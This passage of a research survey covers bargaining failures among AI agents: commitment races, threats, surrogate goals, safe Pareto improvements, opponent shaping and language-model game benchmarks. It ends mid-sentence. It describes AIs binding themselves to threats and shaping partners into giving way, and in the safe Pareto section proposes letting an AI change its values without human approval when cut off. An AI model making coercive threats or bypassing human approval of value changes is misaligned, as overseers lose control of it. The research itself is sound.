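When the loss from a crash becomes ten times as large, crashes become so much rarer that the expected loss falls to less than a tenth of what it was. Each driver's average payoff also rises, from −0.22 to −0.02. Equilibrium play alone therefore gives no reason to expect catastrophe at high stakes, and anyone who does expect one has to explain why the players would depart from equilibrium.

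Agents might fail to reach an agreement because they are wrong about each other. A driver does better to drive on if the probability that the other will swerve is above (C − 2)/(C − 1), where C is the loss from a crash. This threshold is 8/9 when C is 10 and 98/99 when C is 100. If C is 100 and each driver is 99.5 per cent sure that the other will swerve, both drive on and crash. Drivers need more confidence to drive on when a crash would be worse, but they may also have more, because it is harder to believe that anyone would risk such a crash.

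Beliefs like these also hinder compromise. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that if each player expects to drive on while the other swerves, neither will see a coin toss between the two equilibria as a gain. In this version of Chicken, each expects to get 1, whereas the coin toss gives each an average of −0.5. Players also have a reason to claim they expect this when they don't, because the claim amounts to telling the other to swerve.

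Agents can fail to reach an agreement even when they can read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people leave it to AI assistants to arrange a meeting. There are three slots, worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) to the two people, and if the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each assistant can read the other's program. Suppose each person expects the other to send a program that holds out for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that never will. Each person's best response is then to send a program that never gives way. If both do this, the meeting doesn't happen. Both could have sent a more flexible program, but each thought that would be a mistake.

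### Commitment races

Players can also crash because each commits before knowing what the other has done. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for it, and makes threats if it expects the victim to give in. In Chicken, whichever driver first throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other's best response is then to swerve. So each agent wants to commit as early as possible. An agent is ahead in this race if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, regardless of who commits first by the clock.

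Two agents can lock themselves into incompatible commitments if neither knows of the other's. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could each hope for. When the two AGIs meet years later, they go to war.

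These standards can differ greatly. Suppose the two AGIs have to divide 12 units of computing power, and the second can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives them 6 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 8 of the 12 units it could use and the second 4 of the 6 it could use. If the first AGI follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they claim 14 units in total, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

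Kokotajlo was not certain that this was a big problem. He considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replied that an AI could bind itself simply by altering its code, that some AIs would be harder to retaliate against, and that concern for reputation might restrain them less.

### Would prudent agents wait?

One could object that when the result could be a disaster, a sensible agent would not commit itself without knowing what the other had done. It would wait to find out, or make its commitment conditional on the other not having made an incompatible one.

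The Center on Long-Term Risk examines this kind of failure in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in their demands before discovering that the demands are incompatible. Each could instead promise to back down if it discovered a clash, but the other would then have an incentive to demand more. This gives each AI a reason to stay firm.

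The strength of this reason depends on the payoffs. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units. A firm AI always demands 60. A flexible AI also asks for 60 but settles for 40 if the other is firm and for 50 if the other is flexible. Two firm AIs fight, and each gets nothing.

| | The other is flexible | The other is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A flexible AI gets** | 50 | 40 |
| **A firm AI gets** | 60 | 0 |

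This is Chicken again, with commitments in place of steering. If r is the probability that the other AI is flexible, being firm is better when 60r > 50r + 40(1 − r), or r > 0.8. Being flexible is therefore the better policy only while it is not too common, and an AI that is sure its rival is flexible does better by being firm.

The reply is still partly right. If fighting left each AI with −300 instead of 0, being firm would be the better choice only if the probability that the other was flexible exceeded 97 per cent. Few agents should be that sure about a stranger, so high stakes do favour waiting. The remaining danger comes from agents that are too sure their rivals are flexible, and from agents that commit without thinking it through. Kokotajlo considers the second kind likely, because agents have an incentive to commit early, while they still know little. All the agents would gain if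 they all learned more first, but each gains by committing before the others.

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued for the optimistic view in its title. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but he still thought his proposal might prevent a small overlap between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

### The same threat, different priors

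Agents can also disagree about how seriously to take a threat. In the example from the previous section, A threatens to do 0.3 worth of damage to B unless B hands over 0.2. B does better to give in if it thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to carry out the threat. Suppose an AI that has bound itself always announces its threat, while an unbound AI bluffs with the same announcement half the time. B cannot tell which kind it is facing, so its decision depends on its prior, the probability it assigned to A being bound before it heard the announcement.

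If B's prior is 0.8, the probability that A is bound rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89 per cent, and B gives in. If B's prior is 0.3, it rises only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or 46 per cent, and B refuses. If A assumes that B's prior is 0.8 when it is really 0.3, A may bind itself, expecting B to give in, and then have to carry out the threat. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that they began with the same prior.

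Agents that both want an agreement can fail to reach one because they start from different priors. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this the prior selection problem, a counterpart to equilibrium selection. More intelligent agents might still face it, because the available evidence may fit several very different models of the same agent. One proposed remedy is collaborative game specification, in which the agents agree on an explicit model of their situation, including the priors, before they negotiate. Even then, they could make incompatible commitments about how to divide the gains.

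### Giving a threat a harmless target

If agents cannot be sure of agreeing, they might make disagreement less destructive. One method is a surrogate goal, which Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) explain it with a business dispute in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob unless he leaves the local market. Before any such threat, Bob could have told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to work. If the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would be unharmed.

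Alice has to believe that the agent will treat the two threats alike. She also needs a reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead of the original one, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly, but fine-tuning and a procedure with three separate prompts both worked well. In that procedure, the model first checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version. The last prompt leaves out the original threat, so the model cannot refuse on the grounds that burning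 money does its user no harm.

The three-prompt procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuning. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old. The experiments tested only the target of the threat, so they do not show whether a threatener would believe the surrogate goal was real and direct its threats at it.

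### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to a game that leaves no player worse off, no matter how they would have played the original game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces safe Pareto improvements with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each country chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it.

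| | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, yield | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: no army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: no army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, and neither parliament can predict what the commissions will do. The improvement works as follows:

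1. Whatever the other country does, having an army is better than not having one. Left to themselves, both commissions will therefore raise armies and play the game in the four upper-left cells, which resembles Chicken. If both demand the desert, there is a war and each country gets −3.
2. The parliaments instead tell their commissions to choose only between the two options without an army. They also tell them to treat the outcome in which both demand the desert as worth −3 each, although it is really worth 1 each. Each instruction takes effect only if the other parliament gives the matching one, since an unarmed country would otherwise be at the mercy of an armed one.
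3. The commissions now face exactly the same numbers as in the four upper-left cells. They should therefore demand the desert in exactly the cases in which they would have demanded it with armies.
4. If both do, there is no war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Every other combination gives them what it would have given them before.

In the mixed equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one of every 16 disputes and each country's average payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. If both commissions were certain to demand the desert, the instructions would raise each country's payoff from −3 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know which case they are in or agree on who deserves the desert.

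Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption can fail because people respond to names and context. A commission that knows nobody will die may demand the desert more often, whatever its instructions tell it to feel about the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one should count any context that matters as part of the game. Their proofs then apply only when that context is the same in both games.

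### Keeping the demands the same

In the earlier sections, A would not let the war simulator settle the whole dispute because it expected to do better by making a demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a different use for simulated wars, in which the two sides bargain exactly as they would have without the simulator and turn to it only if bargaining fails. When A demands 0.9 of the territory and a tough B refuses, the simulator gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 on average, compared with 0.5 and 0.35 from a real war.

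But a soft B accepted the demand of 0.9 only because a real war would have left it with no more than 0.1. With the simulator, it can expect 0.4 if it refuses. A then gets 0.6 from either kind of B and is worse off than before. A should therefore agree to use the simulator only if it can check that B's negotiator minds a simulated war as much as a real one.

A party could also make tougher demands from the start because it knows that failure will do little harm, much as insured drivers may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to take part only if doing so does not lead the other side to demand more, and it has two candidate tests for this. An agent passes the first if its demand is the same as it would have been if its counterpart had declined to take part. It passes the second, stricter test if its demand is the same as it would have been if it had known beforehand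 that its counterpart would decline. An agent that demands 60 per cent from everyone, but would have demanded 50 had it known that its counterpart would decline, passes the first test and fails the second. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter test is necessary.

The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which recreates the original problem on a smaller scale. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a player can accept whichever improvement the other insists on and usually still gain. DiGiovanni and colleagues go further with programs that renegotiate. If the programs' original demands clash, each proposes a better outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. In the scheduling example, they could fall back on the third slot, which gives each person 1, the same as giving in completely, so neither risks a worse deal by accepting such a fallback.

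DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player can secure at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. The proof makes certain assumptions about what players believe, including that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. In the asymmetric concert game, the guaranteed payoff is 2 for the first friend and 1 for the second. Their total of 3 is much better than nothing, but less than the 5 they would have gotten by going to Bach. The proof does not guarantee more because players can still fail to agree on how to share the rest.

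Recent work has looked for improvements in more kinds of games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check afterwards by watching the players' actions, such as a promise not to use certain weapons. Their 2026 paper adds payments, including payments to outsiders. In its version of Chicken, the players get 3 each if both swerve, 5 and 1 if one drives on, and −9 each in a crash. They agree to write down their choices instead of driving. If both write "dare", they both swerve, which is worth 6 in total, and then pay 24 to an outside investor, so each ends up with −9, as in a crash. They sell the right to this payment in advance and split the price. In the mixed equilibrium each writes "dare" one time in six, so both do one time in 36, and the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit. The players keep that money whatever happens,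 and their incentives in the game don't change.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each number of actions per player from three to nine. Safe improvements were available much more often when the players could pay each other. But payments also tended to make choosing between improvements a harder bargaining problem, since they give the players something more to divide.

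The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but worries that earlier decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then cut the AI off from every human who could approve the change, it could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach anyone. A hasty commitment to a fixed demand could also rule out safe Pareto improvements if it left an AI unable to accept a less destructive way of losing a dispute.

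## How do learning agents behave in Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky?

Agents trained separately often fail to agree in Bach or Stravinsky, even when the same training methods lead them to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, some learning agents force an ordinary partner to swerve, but crash when their partner uses the same method. These experiments use very small games, but they show that training can lead agents to make incompatible demands even when no one programmed them to be stubborn.

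### Training apart and playing together

Stastny and colleagues tested agents in self-play, with the partners they trained with, and in cross-play, with agents from a separate training run. Cross-play imitates negotiation between systems that different companies train separately. Self-play can hide a bargaining problem, because agents that train together have time to settle on one of the possible agreements.

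The experiments used four two-player games:

| Game | Social dilemma? | Asymmetric bargaining problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated Bach or Stravinsky, worth (4, 1) at Bach and (2, 2) at Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

Stastny and colleagues designed the last game for the study. Two coins appear together on a grid. Both players must move onto the "cooperation coin" at the same time to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". The total reward is highest if the players always take the cooperation coin, but one player then gains more than the other. An egalitarian rule would sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a disagreement coin.

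They trained agents with LOLA, which takes account of how the partner learns, and with a version of amTFT, the form of tit-for-tat that punishes a partner for profitable cheating. This version, amTFT(w), can maximise any welfare function w, not only the sum of the players' rewards, and it punishes by minimising the partner's reward instead of just playing selfishly. Stastny and colleagues gave it either the utilitarian function, V₁ + V₂, or an inequity-averse one,

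V₁ + V₂ − β E|e₁ − e₂|,

where V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected total rewards, e₁ and e₂ are running totals in which older rewards fade, and β sets the penalty for inequality. LOLA does not take a welfare function as an input, so the researchers classified LOLA agents by the function that their behaviour in self-play came closest to maximising.

To compare different games, they needed a measure of success that did not favour one idea of fairness. For each welfare function w in the set W used in the experiment, they calculated how far a pair of policies π had got from the disagreement outcome d towards the best possible result, and they kept the highest figure:

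score(π) = max over w in W of [w(π) − w(d)] / [max w − w(d)].

In Bach or Stravinsky, a pair scores 1 if it always meets at Bach, the best outcome by the utilitarian function, or always at Stravinsky, the best outcome by the inequity-averse function. A pair that never meets scores 0, and one that meets at Bach every other evening scores 0.5. A low score therefore means that the pair missed out on available payoffs, not that it divided them unfairly.

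### What happened in cross-play

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, they did somewhat worse than in self-play when they had the same welfare function, and much worse when they had different ones.

An earlier working draft from March 2021 gives the payoffs for Bach or Stravinsky. In it, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, report averages over 40 training runs for each method:

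| Agents | First player's payoff per round | Second player's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse, trained together or separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one utilitarian and one inequity-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

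LOLA agents that trained together earned a combined payoff of about 4, while those that trained separately earned about 2 when paired. The agents could remember only the previous round, so most pairs that trained together settled on one of three simple patterns: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating between them. These match the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash solutions, respectively, though nobody had told the agents to prefer any of them. Different runs of the same program settled on different solutions, and agents from those runs then failed to coordinate with each other.

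The amTFT agents with different welfare functions never chose the same concert, regardless of which player had which function. An agent gains nothing by going to the wrong concert, so amTFT does not count this as cheating and does not respond. Ignoring harmless deviations helped amTFT in the Coin Game, but in Bach or Stravinsky two agents can go to different concerts for a hundred rounds without either changing its behaviour.

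The opposite mistake occurred in the asymmetric Coin Game. When an inequity-averse agent took a disagreement coin to even out the rewards, its utilitarian partner could classify this as defection and punish it, even though the inequity-averse agent was following a reasonable rule.

The evidence is weaker for LOLA in the asymmetric Coin Game. Nearly all the LOLA agents learned something close to the egalitarian outcome, and the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian". Pairs with different labels did little worse than pairs with the same label, as expected when the labels describe almost the same behaviour. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including amTFT runs in Bach or Stravinsky that were supposed to produce the utilitarian outcome but produced the egalitarian one. Discarding runs was reasonable for testing what happens when two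 rules clash, but the results therefore do not show how often such clashes would occur in practice.

### Agents that can change their rule

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents more than one rule. They define a norm as a set of policies that comply with it, a test for violations, and a policy for punishing them. A norm-adaptive policy can switch from one norm to another depending on what has happened so far. Their example is amTFT(W), which takes a set of acceptable welfare functions W in place of a single function w:

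1. The agent picks a welfare function from W and plays the cooperative policy for it.
2. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from W.
3. If the partner is cheating, the agent punishes it as ordinary amTFT would.

The agent checks whether its partner uses a different welfare function before it checks for cheating, so it does not punish the partner for disagreeing about what is fair.

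In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the agents' sets had no welfare function in common. If both agents accept both functions and draw each with equal probability, they have an even chance of matching on each draw, so on average they mismatch once before they agree. The same is true if one agent accepts both functions and the other accepts only one, because the flexible agent redraws until it reaches its partner's function. But agents draw only from their own sets, so if one accepts only the utilitarian function and the other only the inequity-averse one, they never match, however often they redraw.

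The results for the asymmetric Coin Game are less tidy. The table shows the normalised scores in cross-play.

| | Second accepts utilitarian only | Second accepts inequity-averse only | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First accepts utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First accepts inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement over principles does the most damage when each player's principle also favours that player. When the first agent was strictly utilitarian and the second strictly inequity-averse, they scored only 0.12. Making the second agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first flexible raised it to 0.91. When the two agents swapped functions, they scored 0.92, even though they still had no function in common. This is probably because only the disadvantaged player gains from the inequity-averse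 rule. If that player is a utilitarian, it never takes the extra coins that its partner would allow, so neither agent has anything to punish.

### Flexibility can be exploited

An agent that accepts both welfare functions will follow the inequity-averse one whenever its partner accepts only that one, which gives the partner a reason to do so. In the March 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a simple protocol for Bach or Stravinsky. Each agent announces which functions it accepts. If the lists overlap, the agents follow a function drawn at random from the overlap. Otherwise, the first player goes to Bach and the second to Stravinsky.

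| | Second lists utilitarian | Second lists inequity-averse | Second lists both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First lists utilitarian** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First lists inequity-averse** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **First lists both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players list both functions, the first averages 3 and the second 1.5. But the first could get 4 by listing only the utilitarian function, and the second could get 2 by listing only the inequity-averse one. If both do this, they get nothing. This is a game of Chicken, like the earlier example of the firm and flexible AIs. If the other player will list either both functions or only its own favourite, each player does better to list only its favourite when the other is more than two-thirds likely to list both.

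Flexibility carries no such risk when the players have the same preferences. If each concert were worth 1 to both friends, a player who listed both would never do worse than one who listed only one. So methods that help agents coordinate in purely cooperative games may not work in bargaining problems.

The 2021 paper proves that this difficulty is not unique to amTFT(W). Suppose the first player insists on Bach and the second on Stravinsky. Always meeting at Stravinsky is an equilibrium, so the first player cannot gain by insisting on Bach instead. It therefore gets at most 2, which it could have got by giving way. By the same argument, the second player gets at most 1. The paper states this limit for any pair of welfare functions, but the argument establishes it only when each player holds out for the function it prefers. To avoid waste, the first player has to go to Stravinsky whenever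 the second insists. But then the second player will insist, since this gives it 2 instead of 1.

Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between exploitability and robustness. A policy that cooperates with many kinds of partner gives those partners a reason to hold out for more, while a policy that cannot be exploited will sometimes waste what the players could have shared. In practice, the waste can be much greater than the limits of 2 and 1 suggest. In Bach or Stravinsky, the harshest way to punish a partner is to keep going to one's own favourite concert, which is also what a stubborn player does. Two agents that permanently punish any departure from their own rule will therefore get 0 in every later round, although each follows a policy that is optimal by its own welfare function.

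According to the draft, developers can easily agree on a welfare function before training when the setting is a toy game, but this is probably intractable for complex systems, where they would also have to agree on many implementation details. The draft suggests looking for ways to get most of the benefit while exchanging only a little information. Players could also disagree about a random draw between welfare functions, because each would prefer different odds.

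In all these experiments, the agents had a correct model of the game and knew each other's rewards. Real negotiators often hide what they want, and two companies may train their systems in simulators that model the world differently. The researchers also chose the two welfare functions by hand, partly because they were easy to optimise with reinforcement learning, and programmed the switching procedure instead of letting agents learn it. They suggest that future agents could discuss the principles behind different bargaining solutions and choose among those solutions, but did not test this.

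### Making the other driver swerve

Researchers have also tested opponent shaping, a set of methods for influencing how a partner learns, in Chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses a repeated version in which a player gets 1 for driving on while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other drives on, 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash.

M-FOS treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. Each step of this long game is an entire repeated game of Chicken, after which the partner updates its policy and the M-FOS agent chooses its next policy. The agent learns by trial and error which sequence of policies earns the most over 100 steps. Unlike LOLA, it does not need to know its partner's learning rule.

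The table shows the average payoff of the agent named in each row.

| | Against an ordinary learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | 0.00 | −0.97 | −1.03 |
| **LOLA** | 0.94 | −85.96 | 0.87 |
| **M-FOS** | 0.97 | −0.94 | −0.01 |

Against an ordinary learner, LOLA and M-FOS both earned nearly the maximum payoff of 1 by making it swerve almost every time. But when two LOLA agents played each other, each lost about 86 points per round, which means they crashed in roughly 86 per cent of rounds. In the mixed equilibrium, they would crash only once in 10,000 rounds. They crashed so often because each assumed that the other was an ordinary learner that would soon give way.

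Lu and colleagues found that LOLA usually starts to drive on after a single update. This is also why it beat M-FOS, which had to start from a random policy and so became aggressive late. When they let M-FOS choose its first policy as well, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5. These averages sum to −1, so the drivers crashed about once in 200 rounds. As in a commitment race, the agent that became aggressive first had the advantage.

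Two M-FOS agents avoided crashing, but they had trained together under a special schedule. Each first trained only against ordinary learners, then played the other M-FOS agent more and more often. Lu and colleagues based this schedule on a procedure that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed for choosing between equilibria. The result does not show that two M-FOS agents from different developers would avoid a crash, just as self-play in Bach or Stravinsky did not show that separately trained agents would meet.

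*Meta-Value Learning* (2023) reports a similar tournament. Its method, MeVa, estimates the long-run value of each change to the agents' policies. MeVa averaged 0.96 against an ordinary learner and −0.08 against itself, so it too exploited the weaker learner and avoided crashing when it played itself. LOLA again did badly against itself, but lost only 1.64 per round instead of 86. The finding that LOLA does badly against itself therefore seems more reliable than the size of its loss.

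Small language models can learn the same aggressive behaviour. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* trained pairs of agents based on Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to play 20-round games of Chicken. When both were ordinary learners, every training run ended with one agent driving on and the other swerving. The winner varied, so each agent averaged 2 points per round across runs. When one agent learned to shape the other's learning, it averaged 2.98 points and its partner 1.01. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and the partner learned to swerve. This worked even when the partner initially swerved only a quarter of the time.

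The shaper caused no disaster because its partner learned to swerve. To a developer, shaping looks like an improvement in such tests, since it raises the agent's score while crashes stay near zero. Tests reveal the danger only when the partner is also a shaper.

### Partners the agents have never met

DeepMind's Melting Pot is a collection of environments for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. A developer trains a population of agents in a game, then places some of them among background agents they have never encountered, which no longer learn. The collection includes versions of Chicken and of Bach or Stravinsky called "in the matrix". In these versions, players move around a grid collecting tokens that stand for the rows or columns of a payoff table, and the tokens they hold when they meet determine their payoffs.

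*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes two tests for the Bach or Stravinsky version. In one, an agent visits a population of "pure Bach fans", who always choose Bach. In the other, it visits pure Stravinsky fans. To do well in both, the agent has to recognise and follow the local convention, whether or not the convention suits it.

Testing against fixed background agents identifies agents that learned one convention in training and cannot follow another, which is how LOLA agents failed in Bach or Stravinsky. But because the background agents never change, an agent is not penalized for always giving way, and a completely exploitable agent could get the maximum score. The tests also don't measure what happens when two developers' agents meet and both can adapt. In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposed instead measuring the average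 result when independent runs of a method play each other, including runs that used different welfare functions.

### Language models at the concert

Most studies of large language models in these games describe the game in a prompt and record the model's choice, rather than training the model to play. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 realistic scenarios, each based on one of six simple games and played once. Chicken represented brinkmanship, for instance, and Bach or Stravinsky represented disputes over common standards. Each model played both sides, and the study measured how often the outcome gave the highest total payoff.

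| | Average of 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Coordination (both players prefer the same option or do not mind which) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, the average model scored no better than 0.5, the score two players would get by each tossing a coin, since they would choose the same concert half the time. It scored 0.80 in the coordination game, where the players also have to match but have no conflict of interest. The models could evidently coordinate, but not when each side preferred a different concert. These were leading models in late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

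The Chicken scores may overstate how well the models did, because Cobben and colleagues often counted an outcome in which one side gave way as equally good. All the scenarios were also symmetric, so the test could not reveal the disagreements about fairness that Stastny and colleagues studied.

A model can predict what its copy will do by asking what it would do itself. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether this gives copies an advantage in one-shot games without communication, in which models knew that they were playing a copy. In most two-player games, several models did better than the Nash equilibrium would predict. But open-weight models did worse than the equilibrium in Bach or Stravinsky and in games where the players have to choose different actions. Thinking alike probably hurts in these games because two copies fail to coordinate if both insist on their preferred outcome or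 both give way.

When the game is repeated, players can take turns, but models vary widely in how well they do this. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that by the end of a repeated game of Bach or Stravinsky, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. An earlier study by Akata and colleagues, summarised in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), found that GPT-4 could not follow a simple alternating pattern.

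Reasoning before choosing can reduce or improve coordination. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models coordinated in almost all cases when they had to answer immediately. When they could reason first, the second player began to assert its own preference and coordination declined. By contrast, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompting method called "social chain of thought" (SCoT), which asks the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own and significantly improved coordination. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on whether a model reasons about its partner or about its own preferred outcome.

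Letting the models talk does not reliably help either. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that communication consistently improved coordination in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to reduce it in Bach or Stravinsky. The second finding is less certain, because cost limited the number of Bach or Stravinsky trials and the results varied a great deal between models and languages. Still, the difference makes sense, because players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can use a conversation to promise the one outcome that both recognise as cooperative, while players in Bach or Stravinsky can also use it to insist on the concert they prefer.

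## Can every conflict be sorted into one model or the other?

Many conflicts fit both models, and some games meet both definitions. Parties that want to cooperate usually have to agree on terms and then keep to them, so they can fail at either stage. The models are therefore better for describing obstacles to cooperation than for classifying whole conflicts. One dispute can contain several obstacles, and removing one may reveal another.

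### Where the models overlap

The game of Chicken is both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem. Fearon (1998) notes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the political scientist Stephen Krasner grouped Chicken with the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas most game theorists see it as a coordination problem with conflicting interests. Stastny and colleagues draw the categories as overlapping regions.

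A binding contract has different effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, which Krasner grouped together. Both suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma would sign a contract to stay silent, because each expects −2 without it and −1 with it. The two drivers in Chicken could also sign a contract to swerve, which would give them 0 each. But a driver who thinks the other will swerve anyway expects 1 without a contract, and so has no reason to sign.

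The Prisoner's Dilemma also appears in the theory of war. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) classify it as an inability to commit, because both players know everything relevant and would like the same agreement, but neither can bind itself to keep it. Powell's case of an advantage from striking first has the same structure. With the numbers used earlier, two states that hold back and split the territory get 0.5 each. A state that attacks alone expects 0.6 and leaves its victim with 0.2. If both attack at once with even chances, each expects 0.4. Greed is 0.1 and fear is 0.2, both positive, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

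However, not every commitment problem is a social dilemma. In the two-year example of a preventive war, only B, the rising side, is tempted to break the deal. A prefers the promised 1.4 to the 1.3 it would get by attacking.

Repetition turns even the Prisoner's Dilemma into a bargaining problem. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each more than it could secure alone. A player here can secure −2 by always defecting. Two players could instead cooperate throughout for −1 each, or settle on the extortion pattern described earlier, which gives the player who sometimes defects −0.75 and the other −1.5. The same pattern with the roles reversed is just as stable, and all three are efficient. If each player insists on the pattern that favours itself and punishes the other for departing from it, they end up in mutual defection.

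Fearon points out that this applies to nearly all indefinitely repeated games with mixed motives. Researchers can often ignore it when the players are in identical positions, because constant cooperation then gives equal shares and, in a social dilemma, a higher total than taking turns. When the players' positions differ, the equal division may not be the one with the highest total.

Public goods raise a similar question, because somebody has to decide how much each party pays. Suppose a port and four villages need a sea wall that costs 20 and is useless unless finished. The wall is worth 20 to the port and 5 to each village.

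| How they share the cost | Port pays | Each village pays | Port's net gain | Each village's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| In proportion to benefit | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

Under either plan, no community has the usual incentive to free-ride, because if it withheld its share, the others would have too little money for the wall. But if the port offers 4 and each village offers 2.5, they raise only 14 and get no wall. The port could make up the shortfall by paying 6 more, though it may prefer to wait for the villages to raise their offers. Stastny and colleagues mention climate policy as a real case in which disagreements about fairness obstruct cooperation.

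### Bargaining first, enforcing afterwards

In the 1980s, many scholars of international relations asked which two-by-two game best described arms control, trade or monetary policy, and most of them settled on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fearon considers this the wrong question. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, so states have to bargain over which one they want before they can enforce any of them. His model joins the two stages:

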